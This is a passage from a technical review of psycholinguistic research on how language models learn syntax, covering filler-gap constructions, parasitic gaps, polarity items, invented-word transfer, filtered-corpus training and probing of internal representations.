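A learner also has to know that the gap cannot be inside an island, and BLiMP tests this separately. Warstadt and colleagues report that an LSTM trained on Wikipedia scored 73.9% on the filler-gap phenomenon but 46.6% on islands. GPT-2 scored 81.3% and 70.6%.

Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Large Language Models and the Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus*, tested what happens when gaps interact. They were answering Wilcox, Futrell and Levy, who had concluded that language models learn fillers, gaps and islands from text alone, and that children therefore need no inborn knowledge of them. Lan and colleagues agreed that the models handle simple cases, and turned to two rarer constructions:

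- **Parasitic gaps.** The subject of a clause is an island, so "I know who John's talking to is about to annoy you soon" is unacceptable. Removing "you" creates a second gap, after "annoy", and makes the sentence acceptable.
- **Across-the-board movement.** "I know who John met recently and is going to annoy you soon" is unacceptable because only one of the two joined parts has a gap. Without "you" both have one, and the sentence is acceptable.

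The measure is surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's probability, so that a less expected word has a higher value. After an opening that contains "who", the model passes the direct test if it finds "soon" less surprising than "you":

$$\Delta = S(\text{you}) - S(\text{soon}), \qquad \text{pass if } \Delta_{\text{who}} > 0$$

"You" is a very common word after "annoy", and a model might choose it for that reason alone. Lan and colleagues therefore added a relative test, which a model passes if "who" moves its preference towards the gap, compared with an opening that contains "that":

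$$\Delta_{\text{who}} > \Delta_{\text{that}}$$

For example, suppose that "you" has a surprisal of 3 bits and "soon" 8 bits after the opening with "who", and that they have 2 and 10 bits after the opening with "that". Then Δ is −5 with "who" and −8 with "that", so the model fails the direct test but passes the relative one.

On 8,064 parasitic-gap items, GPT-2 passed the direct test 5.6% of the time and the relative test 68.8% of the time. GPT-3 scored 40.9% on the direct test, and no other model in the study exceeded 18.1%. On across-the-board movement, GPT-3 scored 71.6% and the other models at most 30.1%. GPT-3 and GPT-J did well on the relative test, but they were trained on the equivalent of thousands of years of speech. A transformer trained on Wikipedia, or roughly eight years of speech, passed the relative test on only 14.4% of the parasitic-gap items.

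Lan and colleagues conclude that current models provide no evidence against inborn knowledge, and more tentatively that ordinary text contains too little information for learning these constructions. The result is weaker evidence about whether the models have an abstract notion of fillers and gaps. A learner with the rule "every filler goes with exactly one gap" would match "who" with the gap after "talking to" and have no reason to expect another gap. Because its rule is abstract but incomplete, it would do well on simple questions with any vocabulary but badly on parasitic gaps.

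### Replies about the test sentences

Pistotti, Brown and Witbrock (2025), in *Evaluating The Impact of Stimulus Quality in Investigations of LLM Language Performance*, argue that the parasitic-gap sentences were part of the problem. "John's talking to" can mean "John is talking to", which gives the sentence a different structure. Removing the ambiguous items raised GPT-2's direct score only from 5.6% to 7.0%, and its relative score from 68.8% to 72.9%.

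They then had Gemini 2.5 Pro write ten new items with simpler subjects, such as "I know who the story about is likely to amuse soon". GPT-2 passed the direct test on six of them and the relative test on eight. The large increase in the direct score is hard to interpret because the new items also changed the competing word. The old items used "you", "us" or "Kim", while the new ones used only names such as "Anna", which are much less common than "you" after a verb, so "soon" was competing with a less likely word. The relative test corrects for this, but eight passes out of ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 45% to 97%. The ambiguity was a flaw, but fixing it has not yet shown that GPT-2 handles parasitic gaps.

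*Exploring Gaps in the APS* (2025) reports a clearer success for the same model, using 33 items in all four combinations of the two gaps. The measure is surprisal after "who" minus surprisal after "that", so a negative number means "who" made the sentence more expected.

| Gap in the subject | Gap after the main verb | Effect of "who" |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | −2.61 bits |
| No | Yes | −3.50 bits |
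| Yes | No | +1.32 bits |
| No | No | Above zero |

All four effects have the expected sign, and the paper concludes that GPT-2 has generalisable knowledge of how fillers license gaps. This doesn't contradict GPT-2's 5.6% on the direct test, because a word can become more likely after "who" and still be less likely than "you". But the four signs depend only on the gap after the main verb, so a model that ignored the subject would produce the same pattern. The experiment is evidence against GPT-2 using the rule "every filler goes with exactly one gap", since a learner with that rule would accept "who" when the only gap is in the subject. It doesn't show that GPT-2 has learned the special property of parasitic gaps, that the gap in the subject depends on the one after the main verb.

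Larger models seem to do better. *Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models* (2025) compared models' ratings of parasitic-gap sentences with the judgements that linguists expect, and GPT-4 was nearly perfect in English and strong in Norwegian. The parasitic gap came first in some sentences and second in others, so a rule based on the order of the gaps would not explain the result. GPT-4's performance fits the trend in Lan and colleagues' data, where scores rose with very large amounts of training text.

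A model can succeed on each construction separately without treating them as one phenomenon. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) describes the evidence for a shared representation as mixed. Most behavioural results are positive for English, but they are less clear for Norwegian and Dutch, where filler-gap sentences work differently. *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (2025) looks for a common mechanism inside the models instead.

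### Choosing paradigms when linguists disagree

A low *C* can mean that the model lacks a concept, or that the paradigms don't share one. Warstadt and colleagues relied on syntax textbooks to decide what BLiMP should cover, noting that linguists have no agreed set of core phenomena. The choice of paradigms is uncontroversial for agreement, but for NPIs it depends on a theory of what the licensing contexts have in common.

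According to one popular theory, NPIs such as "ever" occur where a statement about a set also holds for its subsets. "I haven't been to France" implies "I haven't been to Paris", but "I have been to France" does not imply "I have been to Paris", so "ever" can follow "haven't" but not "have". The theory does not cover questions or "only", which also allow "ever", and Warstadt, Cao and colleagues wrote in 2019 that there was no accepted unifying theory. A model that is consistent across negation and conditionals but not questions might therefore have exactly the concept this theory describes.

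Researchers can use such disagreements as hypotheses. They would put the same NPIs and the same other words into every context, calculate *C* for each pair of contexts, and check whether it is higher within the groups that a theory proposes than between them. If so, the model's errors follow the theory's categories. The contexts need to be about equally common. Otherwise, two contexts could look like a natural class merely because both are common in the model's training data. DeCarlo and colleagues counted 1,960 conditionals and 142 uses of "only" as a licenser in two annotated collections of English text, and the models did better on more frequent contexts.

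*Language Models Use Monotonicity to Assess NPI Licensing* (2021) raises a related worry about the earlier BERT results. Licensers and NPIs often occur together, so a model could do well in many contexts by learning which words occur near "ever", without learning a category that unites the contexts. Testing licensers that rarely appear near the tested NPI would separate these possibilities, as unseen noun-verb pairs do for agreement.

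Comparisons between phenomena need the same care. On the 28 languages that BLiMPPI shares with the agreement benchmark MultiBLiMP, Güven and colleagues found that six models averaged 4.7 points lower on polarity items than on agreement. They attribute this to NPIs being far rarer. Every finite clause in English has a subject and a verb, whereas many contexts that could contain an NPI don't, so a model sees many more examples of agreement in training.

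For filler-gap sentences, Lan and colleagues leave open whether parasitic gaps and across-the-board movement have the same explanation, and they score the two separately. It makes sense to score any disputed case separately. Here, researchers could calculate *C* over the paradigms that every theory groups together, such as simple questions with gaps at different depths, and report parasitic gaps separately, with human ratings of the same sentences.

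## Testing transfer to constructions missing from training

A model may do equally well on questions ("I know what Mary bought") and clefts ("It is these snacks that Mary bought") because it has one concept of a filler and its gap, or because it learned the two constructions separately from many examples of each. Comparing scores cannot distinguish these explanations, so researchers have to control what the model has seen. They can teach a trained model a new word in one construction and test the word in another, or they can delete a construction from the training text, train a new model on the rest, and test it on the deleted construction.

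### New nouns in 78 sentence structures

Wilson, Petty and Frank taught two invented nouns to BERT and two related models, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, in *How Abstract Is Linguistic Generalization in Large Language Models?* (2023). They used verbs such as "spray" and "load", which allow two word orders:

- I sprayed the paint onto the door.
- I sprayed the door with the paint.

The invented noun "thax" always took the position of "paint", the thing that moves, and "gorx" took the position of "door", the place it ends up. Each model trained on 12 sentences with the same verb and word order, each containing only one of the new nouns. Training changed only the embeddings of the two new nouns.

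The test had 5,616 sentences in 78 structures, with eight verbs of the same kind. The structures included passives, questions and clefts, such as "It was the thax that the gorx was sprayed with". In each position, the model had to give the right invented noun a higher probability than the other. BERT scored 89.2%, DistilBERT 82.6% and RoBERTa 81.0%, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was 4.5 to 9.7 points lower when the two nouns came in the opposite order from the training sentences.

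The models had never seen "thax" in any of the other structures, so stored facts about the word cannot explain these scores. But they had seen ordinary nouns with "spray" and "load" in their original training, and that was enough to produce the scores. After the 12 sentences, the embedding of "thax" was closer to those of mass nouns for things people might spray or load, and the embedding of "gorx" was closer to those of count nouns for possible targets. A model that has already learned where "paint" can appear in each structure can put "thax" in the same places. It could have learned each of the 78 structures separately, without learning how they are related.

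Wilson and colleagues supported this explanation with a further test on sentences with an extra phrase, such as "The gorx with the thax was sprayed with the thax". The probabilities for the invented nouns correlated at 0.77 to 0.79 with those the models had given ordinary mass and count nouns before the experiment.

### New verbs and their partner constructions

Thrush, Wilcox and Levy (2020), in *Investigating Novel Verb Learning in BERT*, had already found similar transfer with verbs. English speakers who hear "I daxed the racket to my friend" can expect "I daxed my friend the racket" to be possible too, because many verbs of giving allow both. Thrush and colleagues showed BERT a new verb in a single sentence with the nouns hidden, and trained only the weights for that verb. They then compared the verb's probability in the partner construction with its average probability in unrelated constructions.

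Across all the verb classes tested, BERT preferred the partner construction 82% of the time, and in about half the tests it scored at or near 100%. Nearly all the scores below 25% came from verbs that BERT had seen with an object and was then tested on without one. After "The boy will dax himself", it scored about 25% on "The boy will dax", but about 75% when the order was reversed.

Similarity to known verbs probably also explains part of this success. Thrush and colleagues trained classifiers to sort the embeddings of real verbs by class, and the classifiers put the new verbs in the right class 69% of the time. Verb classes with better results on one test tended to have better results on the other, but the correlation was only moderate (0.49).

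In another experiment, all the tested nouns and verbs were invented. They formed two groups, each with three verbs and three nouns, and BERT saw each verb with two of the nouns in its group. It then gave the remaining pairs within each group a higher probability than pairs across groups. A model can therefore learn similarities between new words from the few sentences that introduce them, without placing them in an existing class.

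How far a verb transfers can also depend on the sentence that introduces it. Misra and Kim's small models, which learned "pilked" from one sentence, first reproduced earlier findings on how children extend new verbs of giving. In later simulations, transfer seemed to depend on whether the more prominent participant, such as one expressed by a pronoun, came first in that sentence. Misra and Kim present this as a hypothesis for experiments with children.

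### A verb unlike any other

Wilson and colleagues invented a verb, "blork", with preferences that no real verb has, so that models couldn't rely on similar words. They chose six nouns as its subjects and six as its objects, and made sure that the models had no prior preference for either role for these nouns. It is like a video game in which players can blork only mushrooms, clocks and starfish. Someone who knows that should expect the passive "The mushroom was blorked".

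The models were given active sentences like "The cat has always blorked the clock" and were tested on whether they applied the same preferences in other structures. A prediction counted as correct if the model gave the noun a higher probability in its proper role than in the other role.

| Structure | Illustration | BERT | DistilBERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active, blorker first | The cat blorked the clock. | 75.5% | 74.8% | 66.7% |
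| Active, blorked thing first | Which clock has the cat blorked? | 54.2% | 49.4% | 53.6% |
| Passive, blorker first | Which cat was the clock blorked by? | 54.4% | 51.9% | 44.8% |
| Passive, blorked thing first | The clock was blorked by the cat. | 55.7% | 39.9% | 39.5% |

The results fit a surface heuristic in which some nouns go before "blorked" and others after it. This heuristic predicts the structures in the first row correctly and simple passives incorrectly. When both nouns come before the verb, it makes no prediction, and accuracy is close to 50%. Five more BERT models, each trained from a different random start, scored between 21% and 44% on passives with the blorked thing first.

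The passives are weaker evidence than they look, because some English verbs, such as "cost", have no passive. The models handled "blorked" in passives much as they handled "cost", and may have treated it as a verb without a passive because they had seen it only in the active. The questions with "which" do not have this problem, because even "cost" allows similar structures, such as "It was five dollars that the tickets cost". Most of the models were close to guessing on these structures too.

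The two experiments also used different training methods. Adjusting only the new verb's embedding failed even on the training sentences, so Wilson and colleagues let all the weights change and penalised changes to the models' predictions on ordinary text. The training method may therefore partly explain the failure to transfer. Wilson and colleagues also did not test people, and they knew of no study showing that people make this kind of generalisation.

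The experiment rules out the idea that BERT readily applies a general active-passive rule to whatever verb it learns. Larger models may still have such a rule, and no one seems to have published a repeat of the experiment with a newer model. The closest recent evidence comes from Bonial and colleagues, but their invented verbs resembled "sell" or "drag" in meaning, so a model could treat them like those verbs.

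### Deleting a construction before training

An invented word is new, but the constructions around it are familiar. Filtered corpus training makes the construction itself new:

1. Write a filter, a search pattern that finds the construction in the training text.
2. Check by hand how many examples the filter misses.
3. Delete the matching sentences and make up the lost amount with other text.
4. Train several models from scratch on the result, and others on text from which an equal amount was missing at random.
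5. Test all of them on the deleted construction.

Researchers call the deleted sentences direct evidence. Indirect evidence is any other sentence that could help a learner work out the construction.

Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, applied the method to phrases like "a beautiful five days". These are odd because "a" normally goes with a singular noun and numbers normally come before adjectives. Their filter found 2,448 such phrases in a training text of 100 million words, about as much language as a person might encounter while growing up.

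A model passed a test item if it scored the correct phrase above four faulty versions, such as "a five beautiful days" and "beautiful five days". Misra and Mahowald put chance accuracy at 6.25% by treating the four comparisons as independent coin tosses. A fairer baseline is 20%, the rate at which a model that ranked the five phrases in random order would put the correct one first.

| Model | Accuracy |
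|---|---|
| Trained on the full text | about 70% |
| Trained without any detected "a beautiful five days" phrases | 47% |
| 2-gram and 4-gram models | 0% |
| Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) | 83% |

With 20% as the baseline for guessing, *T* is (47 − 20)/(70 − 20), or 0.54. The models therefore kept about half of their above-chance performance on the construction without direct evidence of it. They also kept some of its finer restrictions. People find "a blue five pencils" unacceptable, and both groups of models scored adjectives like "blue" lower than others.

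To find the indirect evidence, Misra and Mahowald then deleted one related pattern at a time along with the construction itself. Unseen phrases became 36.5% less likely on average without two patterns that treat a quantity as a single unit, "a few days" and "six months is a long time". Deleting phrases like "the usual forty dollars" made almost no difference, although these look most like the target. Deleting at least as much random text did less harm than deleting the two quantity patterns.

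These later comparisons measured how probable the correct phrase was, corrected for word frequency and length, but did not test whether the model preferred it to the faulty versions. They are good evidence that related constructions make the phrase more probable, but weaker evidence about which of those constructions the model learns the word order from.

When Misra and Mahowald kept half of the 2,448 sentences, models usually learned more from a half with many different adjectives and nouns than from a half that often repeated the same ones. Together with the n-gram scores, this rules out the explanation that the models passed only by memorising particular phrases.

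### Finding the indirect evidence

Patil, Jumelet and colleagues named the method in 2024. They applied it to 15 kinds of grammatical pattern from BLiMP, using 83 million words of Wikipedia. Deleting the direct evidence for a pattern generally had modest effects. However, for three of the 15, including passives, their filters deleted only the examples that used BLiMP's words. The construction stayed in the training text with other vocabulary, so those three cases test transfer to new words rather than to a missing construction.

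Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, searched for what the models had learned from. They used influence functions, which estimate how the model's loss on a set of test pairs, *f*, would change if one training sentence were missing:

$$\Delta f_i \approx \frac{q \cdot (H^{-1} g_i)}{N}$$

Here Δ*f*ᵢ is the estimated change in *f* when sentence *i* is missing, and *N* is the number of training sentences. The term *g*ᵢ is the rate at which the model's loss on sentence *i* changes with each weight, *q* is the corresponding rate for the test pairs, and *H* is the curvature of the training loss. A sentence has a large helpful influence if weight changes that make it easier to predict also improve the model's answers on the test pairs.

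For each of the 15 patterns, Dai and colleagues picked the 60,000 most influential sentences that did not contain the pattern, about 2.5% of the text, and retrained five models without them. Accuracy fell by a median of 12 points more than after deleting 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency. Shared vocabulary explained little of this difference. The influential sentences did share structure with the pattern, meeting some of the filter's structural conditions 4.7 times as often as the random sentences.

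The influential sentences were also specific to their pattern. Deleting those for one pattern lowered the score on that pattern by a median of 11.4 points and on others by 0.3. Other patterns in the same BLiMP phenomenon lost 2.2 points on average, compared with 0.4 for the rest. This is some evidence that training sentences for one construction help the model with related ones, as they would if the model had a shared concept.

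These retraining runs kept the direct evidence in the text, so they do not show what a model relies on when a construction is missing altogether. The test pairs also came from the same BLiMP templates as the pairs used to select the sentences, so some of the 60,000 may matter only for sentences like those in BLiMP.

### Form without meaning

"Let alone", as in "Max won't eat shrimp, let alone squid", occurs fewer than 300 times in the training text that Misra and Mahowald used. In *Unpacking Let Alone*, Scivetti, Aoyama and colleagues (2025) trained models on the same text to test whether they learned three restrictions on the phrase's form. "Let alone" normally needs a negation, cannot join two full clauses, and cannot appear in a cleft.

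The score compares "let alone" with "and". Removing "not" should harm "I couldn't lift the blue box let alone the red box" more than it harms the same sentence with "and". A model gets credit only if this holds for both orders of the two colours, so guessing gives 25%.

The meaning test used a second sentence. After the example above, the red box should be the heavier one.

| Deleted from the training text | Needs negation | No full clauses | No clefts | Meaning |
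|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98.6% | 88.1% | 96.5% | 4.9% |
| "Let alone" and similar phrases such as "much less" | 91.9% | 97.6% | 93.7% | 9.3% |
| These and comparisons with "more than" or "less than" | 84.9% | 92.1% | 88.9% | 11.2% |
| Every "let" and every "alone" | 62.9% | 0.0% | 7.7% | 6.4% |

Stored examples of "let alone" cannot explain the scores for form in the second and third rows. The training text still contained other evidence about "let", "alone" and sentence structure. Scivetti and colleagues suggest that the models combined what they had learned about the two words from other uses, since accuracy collapsed on two of the three tests when the models were trained without those words.

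A learner could not infer from the separate uses of "let" and "alone" that the phrase requires a negation, so 92% on the negation test without any example of the phrase is suspiciously high. Models trained without either word still scored 62.9% (last row), and Scivetti and colleagues suspect this is because "and" is slightly less natural after a negation, where speakers often use "or". The test therefore partly measures what the models know about "and", and 62.9% is a better baseline for it than 25%.

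The low scores for meaning are below chance, which suggests a consistent bias. The correct second sentence mentions the two objects in the opposite order from the first ("The red box is heavier than the blue box"). A slight preference for keeping the same order would produce such scores if it were stronger after "let alone" than after "and". GPT-4.1 answered 94% of the items correctly when asked directly, so the test is solvable. But it was trained on far more text and tested differently, so the comparison does not show which of these explains its higher score.

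Mackintosh, Tayyar Madabushi and Bonial (2025), in *Evaluating CxG Generalisation in LLMs via Construction-Based NLI Fine Tuning*, also found limits in how larger models handle meaning. They trained two models of about eight billion parameters on the meanings of eight constructions. One was the resultative, as in "She hammered the metal flat", where the hammering makes the metal flat. No verb appeared in both training and test sentences for the same construction. On a separate hand-written test of the same constructions, Llama 3.1's score rose from 57% to 66% and Mistral's from 49% to 63%.

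A harder test included sentences with the same form but a different meaning, such as "buried scholars alive", where the burying does not make the scholars alive. Llama rose from 33%, the level of guessing, to 39%, and Mistral from 36% to 37%. The training thus carried over to new verbs but hardly helped the models distinguish two constructions with the same form.

### Adding a construction instead of deleting one

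Lan and colleagues had improved a model's handling of parasitic gaps by adding examples of them to its training text. Howitt, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizations across filler-gap dependencies in neural language models*, asked whether training on one filler-gap construction improves a model's handling of others. They retrained the LSTM of Gulordava and colleagues after adding 864 sentences to its roughly three million training sentences. Half of the added sentences contained a cleft with a gap ("It is these snacks that Mary bought today"), and half were similar sentences without one. In another version, the added sentences illustrated topicalisation, where the object moves to the front.

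The figures measure how strongly a filler and a gap make each other expected. A negative number is correct, and a positive one means the model has the pattern backwards.

| Construction tested | Example | Before | With added clefts | With added topicalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded question | I know what Mary bought today. | −0.91 | −0.95 | −1.13 |
| Cleft | It is these snacks that Mary bought today. | −0.95 | −1.02 | −0.61 |
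| "Tough" construction | These snacks are tough to buy here. | −1.89 | −1.88 | −1.87 |
| Topicalisation | These snacks, Mary bought today. | +0.20 | +0.80 | −0.12 |

The added clefts did not significantly improve the results for any construction, and the result for topicalisation moved further in the wrong direction. In the island tests, the LSTM improved on clefts but became worse on the "tough" construction, where it no longer penalised a gap inside a relative clause. Howitt and colleagues conclude that the model learns each construction separately, from its surface form.

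Their experiment is a weak test of that conclusion. The LSTM already handled simple clefts before the extra training, so there was little new to transfer. It didn't learn topicalisation reliably even from 864 examples (−0.12 is not significantly different from zero), so it had nothing to transfer there either. The training text also already contained the other constructions, so none of them was missing from training. The results do rule out automatic transfer from a small number of added examples. The damage to the "tough" construction is better evidence of reliance on surface form, because a learner with a single concept of islands should not lose it in one construction while gaining it in another.

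A cleaner version would start with a model trained on text without clefts or topicalisation, add only clefts to the training text, and test topicalisation once the model had clearly learned clefts.

### Leaks and side effects

If a filter misses examples, the training text still contains direct evidence of the construction. In Misra and Mahowald's last hand-checked sample, the filter caught 17 of 18 target phrases, and the eighteenth may have been a typing error. They allowed for 300 missed phrases, but a sample of 18 is too small to rule out a filter that catches only 73%, which would leave about 900 in the text.

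They tested the effect of a leak by replacing 300 of the phrases with a faulty word order, such as "five beautiful a days", and found that the models hardly learned the faulty order. Even a larger leak could not easily explain the main result, because models that saw the faulty order in place of all 2,448 phrases reached only 37% on it, compared with 47% for a construction whose examples were nearly all missing from training.

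How well a filter works depends on the construction. "Let alone" is a fixed pair of words, so a text search finds almost every instance. Finding passives, reflexives and filler-gap sentences requires a parser, and parsers make mistakes on the long sentences that matter most. Researchers should report the share of examples their filter misses for each construction and repeat the experiment with a known number of examples left in.

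Filtering out a construction can also change the rest of the training text. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) reports that deleting direct evidence had no consistent effect on LSTMs or transformers, and that the models even improved at forming questions. The direct evidence for question formation consists of complex sentences, so deleting it may have left simpler text that was easier to learn from. To control for this, randomly deleted sentences need to match the filtered ones in length and complexity as well as in total amount.

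Researchers must also choose where to draw the line between direct and indirect evidence. A narrow filter may leave in sentences that count as direct evidence under a broader definition, and a successful model may have relied on them. Researchers also cannot assume that they know whether a related construction will make the model more or less likely to accept the missing one. Wang and colleagues expected "made me laugh" to teach their models to avoid "laughed me", but found mostly the opposite.

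### What small models can and cannot establish

Training a new model from scratch for each deletion from the training data is practical only for small models. Scivetti and colleagues needed 12 training runs, about 100 hours on one graphics processor, to test a single construction in a model with 97 million parameters. Most of the results above come from models trained on about 100 million words or fewer.

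Success in such a model shows that a learner without built-in grammar can work out a construction from limited indirect evidence. It doesn't show that a large model, which has seen the construction many thousands of times, gets its answers in the same way. Failure is harder to interpret, because the model may have been trained on too little text. That could explain small models' poor grasp of "let alone", as well as the results of a 2024 experiment, cited in *Under the Influence* (2026), in which models learned from direct evidence but did not generalise from indirect evidence.

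Recent experiments are larger. For example, *Under the Influence* filters up to 5.6 billion tokens and tests whether influence functions can recover the sentences from which a model learned a phenomenon. That is far less text than the largest models are trained on, and only their developers could run a deletion experiment at full scale. Outside researchers can still run the nonce-word design on any model with public weights, provided they include an invented verb like "blork" whose behaviour the model cannot copy from a similar word.

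## Comparing internal representations across paradigms

Behavioural tests leave some doubt about whether a model has one concept of a gap or has learned questions and clefts separately. Researchers who have the model's weights can look for further evidence in its internal representations. Each layer of a transformer represents a word as a long list of numbers, which depends on both the word and the words before it.

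Researchers can train a classifier to predict a grammatical property from a model's internal representations, or they can change a representation and check whether the output changes. Outsiders can't do either with commercial models whose weights are secret, so the results below come from models with at most 14 billion parameters.

### A direction for grammaticality

A classifier that predicts a property from a model's representations is called a probe. Wei and colleagues used probes to recover the number of subjects and verbs from BERT. A flexible probe can learn the task from its own training examples, in which case its success is weak evidence about the model. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, therefore chose one of the simplest designs, the mass-mean probe:

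1. Run the model on 1,600 sentences labelled grammatical or ungrammatical, and record the representation of one word in each, such as the final punctuation mark.
2. Subtract the overall average from every representation, so that zero lies in the middle.
3. Average the grammatical sentences (μ₁) and the ungrammatical ones (μ₀), and subtract the second average from the first.
4. Classify a new sentence, with representation *x*, by the side on which it falls:

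$$\theta = \mu_1 - \mu_0, \qquad \text{grammatical if } \theta \cdot x > 0$$

Suppose each representation had only two numbers and θ were (1.2, 0.2). A sentence represented as (−0.3, 0.9) would score −0.36 + 0.18 = −0.18, so the probe would classify it as ungrammatical.

Li and Kim applied this to the last layer of 25 models, the smallest with 14 million parameters. They counted a probe as successful if its accuracy was at least 5% higher than that of the same probe built from shuffled labels, and the difference was significant. Probes built from example sentences in linguistics publications succeeded on 13% of BLiMP's 67 paradigms in the smallest model and on 94% in Qwen3-14B.

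To compare paradigms, Li and Kim used the 40 in which annotators had marked the critical word, where the ungrammatical sentence goes wrong. They built a probe from each paradigm and tested it on all 40. At the word before the critical one, the probes failed, as expected, because neither sentence contains an error yet. At the critical word and at the end of the sentence, many probes succeeded even on phenomena that were not used to build them. Accuracy was still higher when the probe's paradigm and the test paradigm belonged to the same phenomenon, by 14.0% on average at the critical word and 6.6% at the final token. The representation of an error thus seems more specific to its type at the critical word than at the end of the sentence. Paradigms of the same phenomenon also share more words and are more similar in length, which explained part of the variation in accuracy but not the success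 across phenomena.

Three controls tested whether the probes were detecting something other than grammaticality:

- **String probability.** Li and Kim built probes from improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. If the probes had relied on probability, their accuracy should have collapsed. The largest drop in any model was 3.2 percentage points.
- **Plausibility.** They tested probes built from plausible sentences on sentences whose nouns did not suit their verbs. Accuracy fell by 1.1 points on average.
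- **Acceptability in general.** They built a second direction φ from sentences that differed in properties such as truth or how easily people can picture them, and removed it from θ:

$$\theta_\varphi = \theta - \frac{\theta \cdot \varphi}{\lVert\varphi\rVert^2}\,\varphi$$

Accuracy hardly changed. Removing the average direction of other grammar probes instead reduced accuracy to chance, so the method can remove a shared signal if there is one.

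A probe can count as successful here with an accuracy of only 56%. In the five models with the strongest signals, successful probes averaged 66.6% on English. The probability control also applied only to whole sentences. A word can be unexpected in its place even in a fairly probable sentence, so the probes may partly detect local surprise.

*Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* provides independent support. The researchers took 50,000 ordinary sentences and made faulty versions by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. A probe trained on this crude data separated BLiMP's grammatical and ungrammatical sentences better than string probability did, but was worse at separating plausible from implausible sentences. The probe's scores correlated only moderately with log-probability (at most 0.47).

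One direction responds to agreement errors, misplaced polarity items and shuffled words, so it is closer to a general error signal and cannot represent "singular subject" or "gap". It does not show how the model detected the error, since a model that stored which nouns go with which verbs might produce the same signal.

Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, looked for overlap in individual units, where a unit is one position in the list of numbers. For each BLiMP paradigm and each of seven models, they found the 1% of units whose values differed most between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. On average, two determiner-noun paradigms shared 69% of these units, two subject-verb paradigms 40%, and two reflexive-agreement paradigms 23%. Paradigms about quantifiers shared almost none. Setting a paradigm's units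 to zero lowered accuracy on it by 7.6 points, compared with 1.7 for random units, so the models use the selected units.

Different kinds of agreement also shared between 15% and 23% of their units. But as a control, Kryvosheieva and colleagues replaced nouns or verbs without breaking the grammar, and the units that responded to those changes had a 13% overlap with the agreement units, which makes the overlap between kinds of agreement less impressive. The lack of overlap elsewhere doesn't contradict Li and Kim, because a direction can be spread thinly over thousands of units, and a search for the top 1% would miss it.

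### Polarity items in contexts without examples

A probe can test the theory that negative polarity items (NPIs) occur in contexts where a statement about a set also holds for its subsets, which linguists call downward monotone. In *Language Models Use Monotonicity to Assess NPI Licensing*, researchers trained LSTMs on Wikipedia and built probes to separate nine contexts that license NPIs from near-identical ones that do not. They trained each probe on eight contexts and tested it on the ninth.

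They also removed NPIs from one context at a time in the training text and retrained the models. For example, they removed sentences like "Mary rarely ate any cookies" but kept ones like "Mary rarely ate cookies". The last three columns show how often the models gave an NPI a higher probability in the licensing context than in its partner, and the resulting *T*.

| Context | Probe, context withheld | NPI choice, full text | NPI choice, NPIs removed here | *T* |
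|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adverbs ("rarely") | 93% | 88% | 81% | 0.82 |
| Conditionals | 81% | 80% | 65% | 0.50 |
| "No" before a noun | 97% | 93% | 89% | 0.91 |
| "Not" | 91% | 82% | 69% | 0.59 |
| "Only" | 94% | 84% | 74% | 0.71 |
| Quantifiers ("every") | 78% | 79% | 69% | 0.66 |
| Embedded questions | 93% | 85% | 83% | 0.94 |
| Simple questions | 80% | 72% | 68% | 0.82 |
| Superlatives | 66% | 76% | 72% | 0.85 |

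The models kept at least half of their above-chance performance in every context, so the words that usually accompany NPIs cannot explain all of it. However, a probe's success on a withheld context is a poor guide to how well the model's behaviour transfers there. The probe transferred worst to superlatives, yet the models kept most of their ability to place NPIs in them. The probe did better on conditionals, where the models lost the most.

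An LSTM computes a word's probability by comparing its current representation with a vector stored for that word. To link the probe to the output, the researchers also ranked all 50,000 words by how closely their vectors matched the direction of a probe trained on all nine contexts. The median rank of 11 NPIs was 9, compared with about 25,000 expected by chance. The models thus predict NPIs using much the same information as the probe.

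The probe worked almost as well on models trained on text without any NPIs (95% instead of 97% across all contexts), so these models did not learn the category from NPIs. The researchers leave open whether the category is monotonicity or another property that these contexts share. The probe transferred well to "only" and to embedded questions, which the theory does not easily cover, so the LSTMs may have learned something broader than monotonicity.

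### Changing a representation

A probe can find information that the model never uses. To test for use, researchers change the information and observe the output. *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* does this with sentences such as "I know who the man liked", which can end there, and "I know that the man liked", which needs an object such as "him". The researchers run the model on both sentences and copy part of a representation from the first (the source, *s*) into the second (the base, *b*):

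$$b' = b + (s \cdot a - b \cdot a)\,a$$

Here *a* is a direction of length 1. The formula replaces the base sentence's value along *a* with the source's and changes nothing else. The method, distributed alignment search, keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts *a* until the swap makes the model predict the end of the sentence. The score is the natural logarithm of the factor by which the swap changes the odds between the two continuations. If the odds of "him" against a full stop are 10 to 1 before the swap and 1 to 10 afterwards, they have changed by a factor of 100, and the score is log 100, or about 4.6.

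The researchers used three Pythia models and seven constructions, including questions, clefts, relative clauses and topicalisation. They learned the direction *a* from six constructions and tested it on the seventh. In sentences with one clause, the swap had a significantly larger effect on the withheld construction than on either of two controls, at every position in the sentence. One control was subject-verb agreement. The other contrasted verbs that need an object with verbs that don't, so *a* cannot simply represent whether the sentence may end at that point.

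Transfer was weaker when one sentence was about a person and the other about a thing, although this makes no difference to the syntax. It was also weaker from one-clause to two-clause sentences. Directions found in common constructions tended to work in others, and this helped with rare ones such as "Who the man liked was ...". This fits the finding that models learned "a beautiful five days" from more common phrases. The evidence for shared representations outweighs Howitt and colleagues' failure to find behavioural transfer in an LSTM.

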